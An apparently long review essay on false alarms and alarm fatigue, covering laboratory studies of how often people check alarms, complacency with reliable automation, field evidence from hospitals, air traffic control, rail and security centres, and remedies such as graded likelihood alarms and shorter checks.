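Song and Wolfe's experiments suggest that false alarms do little harm when people don't have to go anywhere to check them. Participants watched real dashcam videos lasting one to five seconds and looked for hazards that would have required an immediate response. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and three beeps accompanied 80% of the videos. The beeps helped the 46 drivers respond sooner, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Drivers responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when the beeps came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beeps and hazard came together.

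The second experiment, with 48 drivers, added false alarms. Only half of the videos contained a hazard. For one group, the beeps were right in 80% of the videos, so 20% of warnings were false and 20% of hazards came without a warning. For the other group, the beeps were right only half the time, so they carried no information. This time, the beeps made no reliable difference to how quickly or how often drivers in either group detected hazards. The drivers seem to have largely ignored them.

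The drivers detected hazards that no beep announced about as well as they did in a block with no beeps at all. This is only limited evidence against the idea that false alarms make people miss other things, because the drivers checked each warning by looking at the road, which they were already watching. A false alarm therefore never took their eyes off it. The task was also fairly easy, with an average accuracy of 93%, and the drivers had nothing else to do, so any harm might have shown up only with fainter hazards or a second task. Still, the contrast with the misplaced visual cues suggests that the main danger comes from a check that draws attention elsewhere, rather than from the false alarm itself.

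### From cues to false alarms

There is direct evidence for some steps in the argument that checking false alarms leaves operators with little attention for other events. In the plant experiments, students checked almost every alarm even when 90% were false, and they sent fewer orders. The cueing studies provide direct though uneven evidence that a signal can draw people away from something it does not point to. But none of the experiments described here counted the unannounced events that people missed while checking a long series of false alarms, so the conclusion that they would miss more is an inference from the other results.

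The inference is plausible but could fail in some workplaces. A person who walks to a tank to check an alarm may notice a leak on the way. Checks may also become so routine that they take little thought. Some false alarms may keep people engaged. Smith and colleagues cite a luggage-screening experiment in which people detected threats more accurately when the system's false alarms were for objects that looked clearly different from threats.

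An experimenter could test the inference directly by randomly assigning people to systems with few or many false alarms, giving everyone the same other tasks, and adding the same rare events outside those tasks. Some events would occur during a check and others while no alarm was sounding. Comparing the two would separate the effect of checking from the effect of a busy session. But an event stops being unexpected once it has happened, so each person can provide only one or two useful observations. If 20% of people missed the event with few false alarms and 40% with many, the experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most of the experiments on checking had 12 to 25 people in each group.

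### When alarms are reliable, people stop watching

Fewer false alarms should leave operators more attention for everything else, but people who trust an automated system also check the raw data less often and may then miss events that the system has missed. Researchers call this complacency when people monitor too little and performance suffers as a result. Gouraud and colleagues describe the first experimental evidence, from a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants detected over 70% of engine failures when they monitored the engines themselves. They detected far fewer of the failures that an automated monitor had missed, but only when they had other tasks besides watching the automation.

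*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bailey and Scerbo (2007) gave people a flying task and an automated system that found and fixed failures on several displays. The system was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses people caught, and this effect persisted as they gained experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes.

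In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency mainly as a shift of attention towards tasks that people do by hand. Merritt and colleagues, who summarize the review, note that this shift can be rational when the automation is very reliable. An operator who rarely looks at a gauge that the automation almost always monitors correctly may be using their time well, even if they eventually miss something. Whether they are complacent depends on how often they should have looked, which is hard to determine.

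Operators may also fail to make good use of the attention that reliable automation frees. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots thought about unrelated matters, instead of planning the rest of the flight, more often when the automation did more of the flying and they had no interaction with it. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free mental resources for such thoughts, but note that the mind wandering might come before the complacency.

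### Covering for an alarm system that misses events

Onnasch and colleagues studied the opposite problem, alarm systems that never gave a false alarm but failed to signal some events. They had 65 students keep a moving cursor on target with a joystick, manage fuel levels in a set of tanks and watch four engine gauges, all with equal priority. The students worked for three 10-minute blocks, each with 16 engine failures. A failure disappeared after 10 seconds if nobody responded. One group had no alarm system, and the other four had systems that signalled 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 failures.

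*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a 2012 conference paper by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on the same experiment, also reports how many of the unsignalled failures the students found on their own. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Failures signalled, out of 16 | Unsignalled failures that students found | All failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (no alarm system) | 73% | 73% |
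| 11 | 75% | 91% |
| 12 | 71% | 92% |
| 14 | 58% | 93% |
| 15 | 51% | 96% |

Students with better alarm systems found a smaller share of the failures that the systems missed. This pattern matches the earlier work on complacency, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically reliable, partly because the best system missed so few failures. Its 13 users had only 39 unsignalled failures between them and found 20. The best system and its users together missed about 2 of 48 failures per person, while students with no alarm missed 13. People can therefore become worse at catching what the automation misses even though fewer events go undetected overall.

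Eye-tracking showed that the students with the worst system kept up by spending more of their time looking at the gauges over the three blocks, much like the students with no alarm system. The increase came entirely from periods when no alarm was showing. They took this time mostly from the cursor task, where their average error rose from 118 to 127 while every other group improved. Some of that rise may be a return to the average, since they had started with the lowest error of any group, but they also looked at the cursor less. Students with the two best systems looked at the gauges least and at the cursor for longer.

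Students also looked at the gauges more while an alarm was showing, and their share of time on the fuel task fell from 22.2% to 20.5%, a small but reliable drop. Every alarm was true, but students still had to find out which of the four gauges had failed. An operator checking a false alarm would have to do much the same.

The failures that the alarm missed in this experiment were easy to look for, because students knew what a failure looked like and which four gauges to check when they stopped relying on the alarm. The experiment had no events outside the three tasks, such as smoke in the corner of the screen, and students who worked harder to cover for the alarm would have had less time to look for them. Raising an alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms may lead operators to cover for it in the same way, because it will miss more events.

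## Evidence from hospitals, air traffic control and security centres

Most participants in the experiments on checking were students who used an unfamiliar alarm system for an hour or two. Nurses, air traffic controllers and security analysts work with the same alarms for years and know a good deal about what sets them off. Their mistakes can kill a patient or let an intruder into a network, and they can't easily put their other work aside. Researchers who study them can rarely choose how many alarms are false or how long a check takes, so field studies are better at showing what professionals do than why they do it.

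### False alarms, needless alarms and floods

Hospital alarms are harder to classify as true or false than those in the simulated chemical plant, where a container was either faulty or sound. A monitor may correctly report that a child's heart rate has passed a set limit when the child is only crying. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a US children's hospital for 210 hours. Half of the 40 patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Because a correct alarm may not require a response, the researchers judged whether each alarm was valid and, if so, whether it was actionable. A valid alarm correctly described the patient's physical state. An actionable alarm also led staff, or should have led them, to treat the patient or consult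 a colleague at the bedside.

| Unit | Alarms about the patient's condition | False | Correct, but no action needed | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,014 | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| General ward | 1,431 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

Only a quarter of the intensive care alarms were false, but seven in eight needed no action. Of the heart rate alarms, 95% were correct but only 1% needed action. Perfect sensors would have prevented about 62% of the needless alarms on the ward but only 28% of those in intensive care. The remaining needless alarms came from alarm limits that did not suit the patient or from changes that did not matter.

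A nurse who checks either kind of needless alarm finds nothing to do, so the relevant PPV for deciding whether to check is the share of alarms that need action. This was 0.13 in intensive care and 0.01 on the ward, while the lowest PPV in the chemical plant and drone experiments was 0.1. At 0.01, checking is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to one real problem outweighs the burden of 100 checks. It easily does for a child who has stopped breathing, but less clearly for one who needs a small adjustment to their oxygen.

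In an alarm flood, many alarms arrive within minutes, often because one fault has upset a whole plant, and most of them may be true. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Checking them all at 8 seconds each would have taken about 37 minutes of work, and the two operators had 22 minutes between them. They could not have found the important alarms by checking each in turn, even if every alarm had been correct. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, list poor alarm handling as a contributing factor in both this explosion and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

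### Alarm counts in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most of these only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That comes to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or one every 7.7 minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those two beds alone.

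Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm. They compared each alarm with the patient's other signals. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if the pressure in the patient's artery had not dropped. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Nobody classified the other 2.5 million alarms, so this figure does not cover all hospital alarms, although people often quote it as if it did.

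Some of the false alarms occurred because the heartbeat signal was too weak in some electrical leads on the patient's chest, but clear in others. Many of the true alarms were needless too. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Staff also set off alarms themselves when they move a patient or disconnect a sensor. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) summarizes a week-long count by Lawless in a children's intensive care unit. Staff handling caused 26% of the 2,176 alarms, another 68% were false, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. In the newborn unit described in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. Alarms that staff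 set off add noise but take little checking, because the nurse can see the cause.

Outside intensive care, there are fewer alarms per patient, but each nurse has more patients. Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2016) calculated that a nurse with four monitored patients on a general children's unit would face a monitor alarm every four minutes on average, in addition to alarms from pumps and other equipment.

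A recent study in Nairobi shows how much the number of alarms depends on the alarm limits. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies over about 16,200 hours, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. About 44% of oxygen readings were above the upper limit of 96%. Too much oxygen can harm premature babies who are receiving it, but high readings are normal in those breathing ordinary air. The study's instructions recommended switching off the upper limit for babies without extra oxygen, but staff did not always do so. The researchers did not measure how staff responded or whether each alarm needed action, so they could only infer from the short durations that many alarms were needless.

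### How often nurses check

Nurses check a far smaller share of alarms than the students in the plant experiments, who checked nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.1 when they had one other task. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses in two-hour sessions and asked them to think aloud whenever they noticed an alarm. The nurses noticed 45 alarms from outside a patient's room and went to the room for 15 of them. Only 14 of all 207 responses (7%) involved treatment such as clearing an airway or adjusting oxygen.

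When the nurses did not go to a child after an alarm, they could usually explain why. The alarm had stopped quickly, a parent or colleague was with the child, or they had just examined the child themselves. They were using what they already knew to make a quick, imperfect check. A parent at the bedside may not recognize a serious change, but the nurse can still judge whether a particular alarm is needless better than someone relying only on the monitor's overall record.

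Nurses can also fail to respond because they never heard the alarm. In the sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms, while the observers recorded responses to only 175. Twice, a nurse said that she could not hear her other patients' monitors from the room she was in. A low response rate therefore doesn't show how many alarms nurses decided to ignore.

In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) stationed observers in two intensive care units in Israel and counted any visible reaction to an alarm, even a raised head, as a response. They left out alarms that were irrelevant or sounded while staff were already at the bedside. Staff reacted to only 50% of the remaining monitor alarms in the adult unit and 65% in the children's unit, and these shares hardly changed after nurses gained authority to set the alarm limits. Nurses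 may have recognized some alarms by ear without looking up, so staff probably noticed a somewhat higher share than the observers recorded.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* used a stricter standard, which required nurses to interpret an alarm and then either deal with its cause or tell a doctor. Before training, intensive care nurses did this for 38.9% of alarms. The remaining 61.1% included alarms that nurses silenced, ignored or answered late, so nurses may have eventually checked some of these.

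Checking an alarm on a hospital ward takes much more work than clicking on a simulated container. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, list the usual steps when the only signal is a sound from a patient's room. Someone has to work out which patient the alarm is for and who is responsible for that patient, stop what they are doing, walk to the room, read the alarm, check the patient's other signs, and then find their place again in the earlier task. At a PPV of 0.01 and with several patients waiting, a nurse who did this for every alarm would have little time for anything else.

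### Slower responses after many needless alarms

Bonafide and colleagues also tested whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They measured how long nurses took to respond to 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. A nurse responded by entering the room or looking in through a door or window. The researchers then grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

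| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
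| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold from the lowest group to the highest. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slow responses became much slower. In statistical models, both higher groups were slower than the lowest in each unit, but the difference between the two higher groups could have been due to chance.

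This pattern is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but there are other possible explanations. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond late and may also leave a loose sensor unfixed, which causes more needless alarms. Slow responses would then be a cause of the alarms as well as a result of them. Sicker patients may also set off more alarms, and nurses who already know their condition well may see less need to hurry. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or severity of illness. To separate these explanations, a hospital could randomly assign patients to different alarm limits or delays and compare how quickly nurses respond to the same kinds of events.

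Even if the needless alarms did cause the delays, the nurses may have been reasoning well. The researchers counted alarms from the same patient, and if a patient has had 80 needless alarms in two hours, the next one will probably be needless too. As with the loose sensor that keeps repeating the same false alarm, it is sensible to check less often.

A larger 2017 video study by Bonafide and colleagues gives some support to this view. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. They responded fastest to alarms for deadly heart rhythms. They also responded faster if they had only one patient, no family member was at the bedside, or they had less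 than a year's experience. Their responses slowed slightly with each hour of the shift.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that Bonafide concluded the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. In a commentary, Sowan and Reed called the long response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse in hospitals with fewer resources. Both views fit the data, because nurses can predict most emergencies correctly and still respond many minutes late to a rare one whose alarm looks like all the needless ones.

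The fast average may also partly result from how researchers define an actionable alarm. A low-oxygen alarm counts as actionable if a nurse arrives within a minute and treats the patient, but the same alarm may count as needless if she arrives after ten minutes and the oxygen has recovered by itself. The 2015 definition reduces this problem by including alarms that should have led to action, but reviewers still have to recognize such cases from a recording.

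### The uses and limits of "alarm fatigue"

Hospital staff and researchers usually call the problem alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues say it occurs when clinicians become desensitized by large numbers of alarms, many of them false or irrelevant. They describe a patient's death in 2010 that brought the subject into the news. Several alarms for a low heart rate sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

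US accident investigators reached a similar conclusion about a collision between two metro trains in Washington in 2009. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect a stopped train. The control system alerted dispatchers to faulty circuits about 8,000 times a week, or once every 76 seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board believed that so many alerts would have thoroughly desensitized the dispatchers. Investigations like these start from a disaster, so they can't show how often staff who faced as many alarms caught a problem in time.

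The term "alarm fatigue" covers several different processes. A nurse may stop hearing a familiar sound, hear it and judge that it is probably needless, or take it seriously but be unable to leave another patient. A nurse who has stopped hearing alarms should be slow to answer even the important ones, while one who has learned to tell them apart should be slow to answer only the unimportant ones. The results of the 2017 video study fit the second pattern better. Fernandes and colleagues define alarm fatigue as the lack of response itself, and under that definition it can't explain why nurses don't respond.

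Questionnaires give conflicting evidence on whether nurses with alarm fatigue ignore alarms. In *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (2023), intensive care nurses had high alarm fatigue scores but said they responded to alarms immediately. Their scores had almost no correlation with their mental workload (0.127). The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Nurses may ignore alarms more or less often than they report.

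An experiment by McFarlane and colleagues suggests that much of the delay comes from the effort of finding out what an alarm means. Sixteen nurses each cared for five simulated patients in a realistic 20-bed ward. Their median response time to important alarms was 8.1 minutes with the usual equipment, and 3.3 minutes when they wore a device that showed them alarm information wherever they were. The device did not reduce the number of alarms, so it should have helped little if the nurses had simply become numb to them. The lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

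The evidence on how alarms affect nurses' other work is weaker. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) cites an estimate that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms. In one survey in the 2026 review, 87% of nurses said that alarms interfered with their work. But none of these hospital studies measured what nurses left undone because of a needless check, and a camera in a patient's room can time a nurse's arrival but can't record work missed elsewhere.

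### Why controllers may show no cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers in the US receive a Conflict Alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning when an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites estimates by Friedman-Berg and Allendoerfer (2008) of how often controllers did not need to intervene. For aircraft en route, this was the case for 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of altitude warnings. Closer to airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

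Few details are available on how many of these alerts were strictly false, but Ruskin and colleagues explain how correct calculations can produce needless ones. An aircraft that is descending fast may trigger a warning because the software has no data on the pilot's plan to level off. The software may also warn about two aircraft that briefly point at each other on curved approaches to parallel runways, although both will turn away. A controller may have dealt with a conflict already but have no way to record this in the system.

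*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for a cry-wolf effect using flight records from around 495 real conflict alerts. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts more often or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

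This result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of the alerts were true, slightly more than the 39% at which people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly. The controllers could also check an alert with almost no extra effort, because an en route alert is a blinking label on the radar display they are already watching. The centres also differed in other ways, such as their traffic, which could have hidden a small effect of false alerts.

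Very few of the altitude warnings need action, but Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers tend to treat them as more urgent than conflict alerts and respond to them faster. If only the share of needless alerts mattered, controllers should have done the opposite. They have little time to check again when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, so they seem to consider the possible consequences as well as the odds that a warning needs action.

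Needless alerts can still harm controllers' performance. Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Rovira and Parasuraman in which both false alarms and misses made controllers perform worse. Ruskin and colleagues also reviewed 370 relevant safety reports from 2015 to 2020 and interviewed former controllers. Such reports can show how alerts go wrong, but not how often, because people file them voluntarily, usually after something notable has happened.

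### Rail operators who expect the alarm

Operators in a railway's electrical control room receive few alarms. Dadashi and colleagues observed six of them at a London control room for 18 hours and recorded only 22 alarms. Half were expected, mostly because maintenance crews were working on the line. Operators usually compared several displays to confirm that an unexpected alarm reflected a real fault. For expected alarms, they usually consulted no other sources, and their main contact was by telephone with the maintenance team.

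This saves time, but operators described cases in which a new fault set off an alarm near planned work and they at first took it for part of that work. Knowing about one problem can make an operator dismiss another. The same could happen to a controller who assumes that an alert refers to a conflict they have already resolved, or to a nurse who blames a loose sensor for the twentieth alarm. The operators had difficulty with the timing of alarms rather than the total number, which was low. They found alarms hardest to deal with at peak times, when they were fully occupied with other work.

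### Alerts in security centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intrusions. Software flags unusual activity, and analysts decide whether it is an attack. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI in which teams said they received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false. Vectra AI sells software meant to reduce this burden, and the 83% figure is the analysts' own estimate.

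Still, teams plausibly leave many alerts unchecked. If each check took five minutes, 4,484 alerts would need about 47 people working eight-hour shifts with no other duties. A team that checked a third of its alerts at random would leave about two-thirds of the true ones unexamined. How many true alerts analysts miss therefore depends on how well they choose which ones to check.

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about how they make this choice. The practitioners reported having to check many false alerts by hand, but they attributed most alerts to what the researchers call benign triggers. In these cases, the software correctly detects an unusual action that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a tool that intruders also use. Many "false positives" in security thus resemble the correct but needless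 alarms in intensive care, and a more accurate detector would not remove them without information about the organization. Interviews can't establish how common each kind is, so the 99% in the title is not a measured rate.

Analysts learn which types of alert usually have a harmless explanation and ignore them, which Conklin and colleagues consider rational. This habit is riskier than it is in a hospital because an intruder can deliberately imitate an administrator. Analysts also get poor feedback. A nurse who ignores a true alarm will often find out within the hour, but an intrusion can stay hidden for months, and some may never be discovered. This makes it hard to measure what analysts miss, and neither the vendor's figures nor the interviews measure it.

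Language models can speed up a check by explaining an unfamiliar command or gathering background information. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months of real work. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of technical data and to improve their writing, and made the final judgements themselves. According to Conklin and colleagues, the study recommends that such tools present evidence instead of telling analysts what to decide. A record of questions can't show whether the analysts caught more intrusions or spent the time they saved on other threats.

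AI agents can also investigate alerts and write a step-by-step explanation for a person to review. Conklin and colleagues warn that these explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them, so the analyst's attention still limits how many can be reviewed. They describe a submarine technician who would watch for intrusions on nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track nearby vessels. An alert about a serious intrusion could appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. At sea, the crew could not fix the causes of some alerts, and others would never clear because they came from the way the system was installed. They propose showing the technician fewer low-value alerts when the submarine's data suggest that the crew is busy, but they have not yet tested whether those data predict how well people review alerts.

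Reading an AI's explanation may also be a poor way to check an alert. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations often do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Relying on the explanation alone is therefore much like checking an alarm against the faulty sensor that triggered it. To find out whether the alert is true, the analyst has to look at the underlying records, which takes much of the time the explanation was meant to save.

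## Ways to make checking rarer or cheaper

Remedies for false alarms can save time in three ways, because the time that checking takes depends on three quantities:

share of time = alarms per minute × share of alarms checked × seconds per check / 60

In the chemical plant with a PPV of 0.1, an operator who checks all 2.5 alarms a minute at 8 seconds each spends 34% of the time on them. Halving the number of alarms, the share checked or the time per check would halve that figure if the other two stayed the same. But they may change, because operators who get fewer alarms, better alarms or an easier check can change how often they check.

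### Warnings graded by likelihood

Most alarm systems give the same signal for a reading just past the threshold as for one far beyond it, although the more extreme reading is much more likely to mean a real event. A likelihood alarm distinguishes between them by using at least two thresholds. A reading past the lower one triggers an amber warning, and a reading past the higher one triggers a red alarm. Operators could then act on red alarms at once and check only the amber warnings.

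Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). People did a tracking task while a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a display of four numbers was to contain a signal. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alerts improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult, but did not affect tracking. The experiment had only four participants.

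Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in 2014, with 60 students and the chemical plant task. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. An ordinary alarm system and a graded one each flagged 68 of the 100, and half the students using each system could check the raw data.

| Signal | Number per 100 containers | PPV | Answered, no check possible | Checked, when possible | Answered unchecked, when a check was possible |
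|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 68 | 0.43 | 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded system: amber warning | 52 | 0.29 | 31% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded system: red alarm | 16 | 0.88 | 99% | 37% | 63% |

When students couldn't check, they made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system, but when they could, they made few mistakes with either system. Users of the graded system sent more correct orders whether or not they could check. They also trusted their system more, and the type of system accounted for about 16% of the variation in trust that the experiment's other factors did not explain.

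The percentages in the table imply that students made about 63 checks per 100 containers with the ordinary alarm and 54 with the graded one, or 14% fewer. The whole reduction came from the red alarms, since students checked amber warnings as readily as ordinary alarms. Even if they had acted on every red alarm without checking, they would have made only about 24% fewer checks than with the ordinary alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that the option to check reduced orders only for users of the ordinary alarm, but their statistical test showed no sign of this difference between the two systems.

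Grading would save even less where critical events are rare. If one container in 100 were faulty and the thresholds stayed the same, only about 6% of the signals would be red alarms, and only about 14% of those red alarms would be true. To restore a PPV of 0.88, the designer would have to raise the upper threshold so far that red alarms would identify fewer than 1% of the faulty containers, assuming the readings follow normal curves.

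Grading can also lead people to miss events. About half of the faults in the experiment triggered only an amber warning. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber warnings, and students who couldn't check left 69% of them unanswered.

### More grades or a higher threshold

Alarms with more warning levels might better separate true signals from false ones. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with a three-stage and a four-stage system (counting the green light as a stage). Each system flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and none of the 44 students could check whether a warning was correct. For every 100 containers, the four-stage system split the amber warnings into 18 that were correct 50% of the time and 34 that were correct 18% of the time.

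Students answered 38 of the 68 ordinary alarms. With three stages, they answered all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four, they answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 likelier warnings and only 1 of the 34 less likely ones. Each added stage reduced wrong decisions, but only because students made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed about the same number of faults and sent about the same number of orders with all three systems.

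Students treated the warnings least likely to signal a real fault much like green lights, so they may have been using the four-stage system as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. The same laboratory later tested this with another 60 students by adding an ordinary alarm whose threshold lay between the two kinds of warning. This halved the number of alarms and gave a PPV of 0.69. Students with this system answered almost every alarm and made better decisions than those with any other system. They also missed the fewest faults, although the system failed to flag about 7 of every 30. Students with the more sensitive systems missed more because they left so many signals unanswered. The number of orders again hardly differed.

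This result supports higher thresholds where people can't check alarms and critical events are common. It doesn't apply to operators who check nearly every alarm. They already catch most of the events that a low threshold flags, so a higher threshold would save them time but cause more misses.

### Why graded alerts failed in the cockpit

Graded alerts did not help pilots overall in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments. An intermediate alert marked aircraft that would pass 3 or 4 miles away, close to the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass. With the neutral threshold, the average tracking error was 282 with graded alerts and 265 with ordinary ones. Grading sped up responses to conflicts when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard. With the lower threshold, grading did not reliably change tracking error, but pilots judged conflicts less accurately when tracking was hard.

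The cockpit result may reflect how little the alert levels differed in accuracy. In Wickens and Colcombe's event counts, 81% of the highest-level alerts and 78% of the ordinary alerts were true with the neutral threshold. With the lower threshold, 71% and 72% were true. In the plant, a red alarm was true 88% of the time and an ordinary alarm only 43%. The pilots therefore had an extra kind of alert to interpret but almost no more reason to act on the most serious one without looking than on an ordinary one. Wiczorek and Manzey also question whether the cockpit alert was a likelihood alarm at all, since its levels reflected the distance between aircraft. The cockpit result is better evidence against grades that carry little information than against grading in general.

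### Telling operators how often alarms are true

A simpler remedy is to leave the alarms as they are and tell operators what share of them are true (the PPV). The plant experiments give little reason to expect that this would reduce checking. Students in those experiments knew how poor their alarms were, but still checked nearly all of them when they had one other task.

Schuler reanalysed a drone experiment by Du and colleagues (2020) in which 60 students learned either their aid's hit and correct rejection rates, its overall share of correct reports, or its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV). The table shows results from the second half of the session with the less reliable aid, which had a PPV of 0.54 and an NPV of 0.92.

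| What students learned | Alarms checked | All-clear reports checked | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 65% | 64% | 256 |
| Overall share correct | 68% | 49% | 265 |
| PPV and NPV | 74% | 14% | 278 |

Telling students how often the aid's reports were correct made no reliable difference to how often they checked alarms. It mattered mainly when the aid reported no threat. Students who knew that 92% of these reports were correct mostly stopped checking them, which left more time for tracking. A hit rate is less useful for deciding whether to check, because the operator also has to estimate the base rate of threats.

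People often reason better about probabilities shown as counts of cases, called frequencies, than as percentages. Schuler tested both formats in the experiment with 78 drone operators and a PPV of 0.67, where the informed groups ended up checking about as many alarms as the uninformed one. In the last quarter, students averaged 276 points without information, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies, differences that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the uninformed group is less secure because that group's data came from the earlier drone experiment.

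Frequencies did affect how students responded to all-clear reports. By the end, 10 of the 26 students who saw frequencies accepted nearly every all-clear report without checking, compared with 5 in the percentage group and 4 in the uninformed group. A quarter of the all-clear reports were wrong, so skipping the checks saved time but risked more misses.

An operator also needs more than the PPV to decide whether to check. None of the groups learned in advance how many tracking points a check would lose them on average. An experiment with a low PPV that told participants both the PPV and this average loss would be a better test. In a real control room, someone would also have to record which alarms were true and update the PPV as the base rate changed.

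### Making each check shorter

Designers can shorten a check by showing the raw reading or camera image beside the alarm or on a device the operator carries. A carried device sped up nurses' responses in the experiment by McFarlane and colleagues.

But an easier check may also tempt operators to check alarms they used to ignore. Suppose an operator checks 30% of the plant's alarms at 14 seconds each, which takes about 18% of the operator's time. If each check takes 8 seconds but the operator now checks every alarm, checking takes 34% of the time. Shortening the check from 14 seconds to 8 saves time only if the number of checks grows by less than 75%.

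The additional checks may be worth making, because a check that takes less effort is worthwhile over a wider range of PPVs. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, the option to check greatly reduced wrong decisions but lowered the number of orders. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the stakes and on how much a quick look reveals.

The direct evidence on shorter checks is limited. Students in the plant experiments checked only slightly more alarms with the shorter check, but most were already checking nearly every alarm. An experiment with operators who usually skip the check would show whether shortening it increases their total workload.

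### Removing alarms before they sound

On older control panels, every new alarm needed its own wiring and space. Software made alarms almost free, and engineers began adding them by habit, often setting them to go off at 20% and 80% of a reading's range. Many of those alarms sound repeatedly for the same problem, or sound when the operator doesn't need to do anything.

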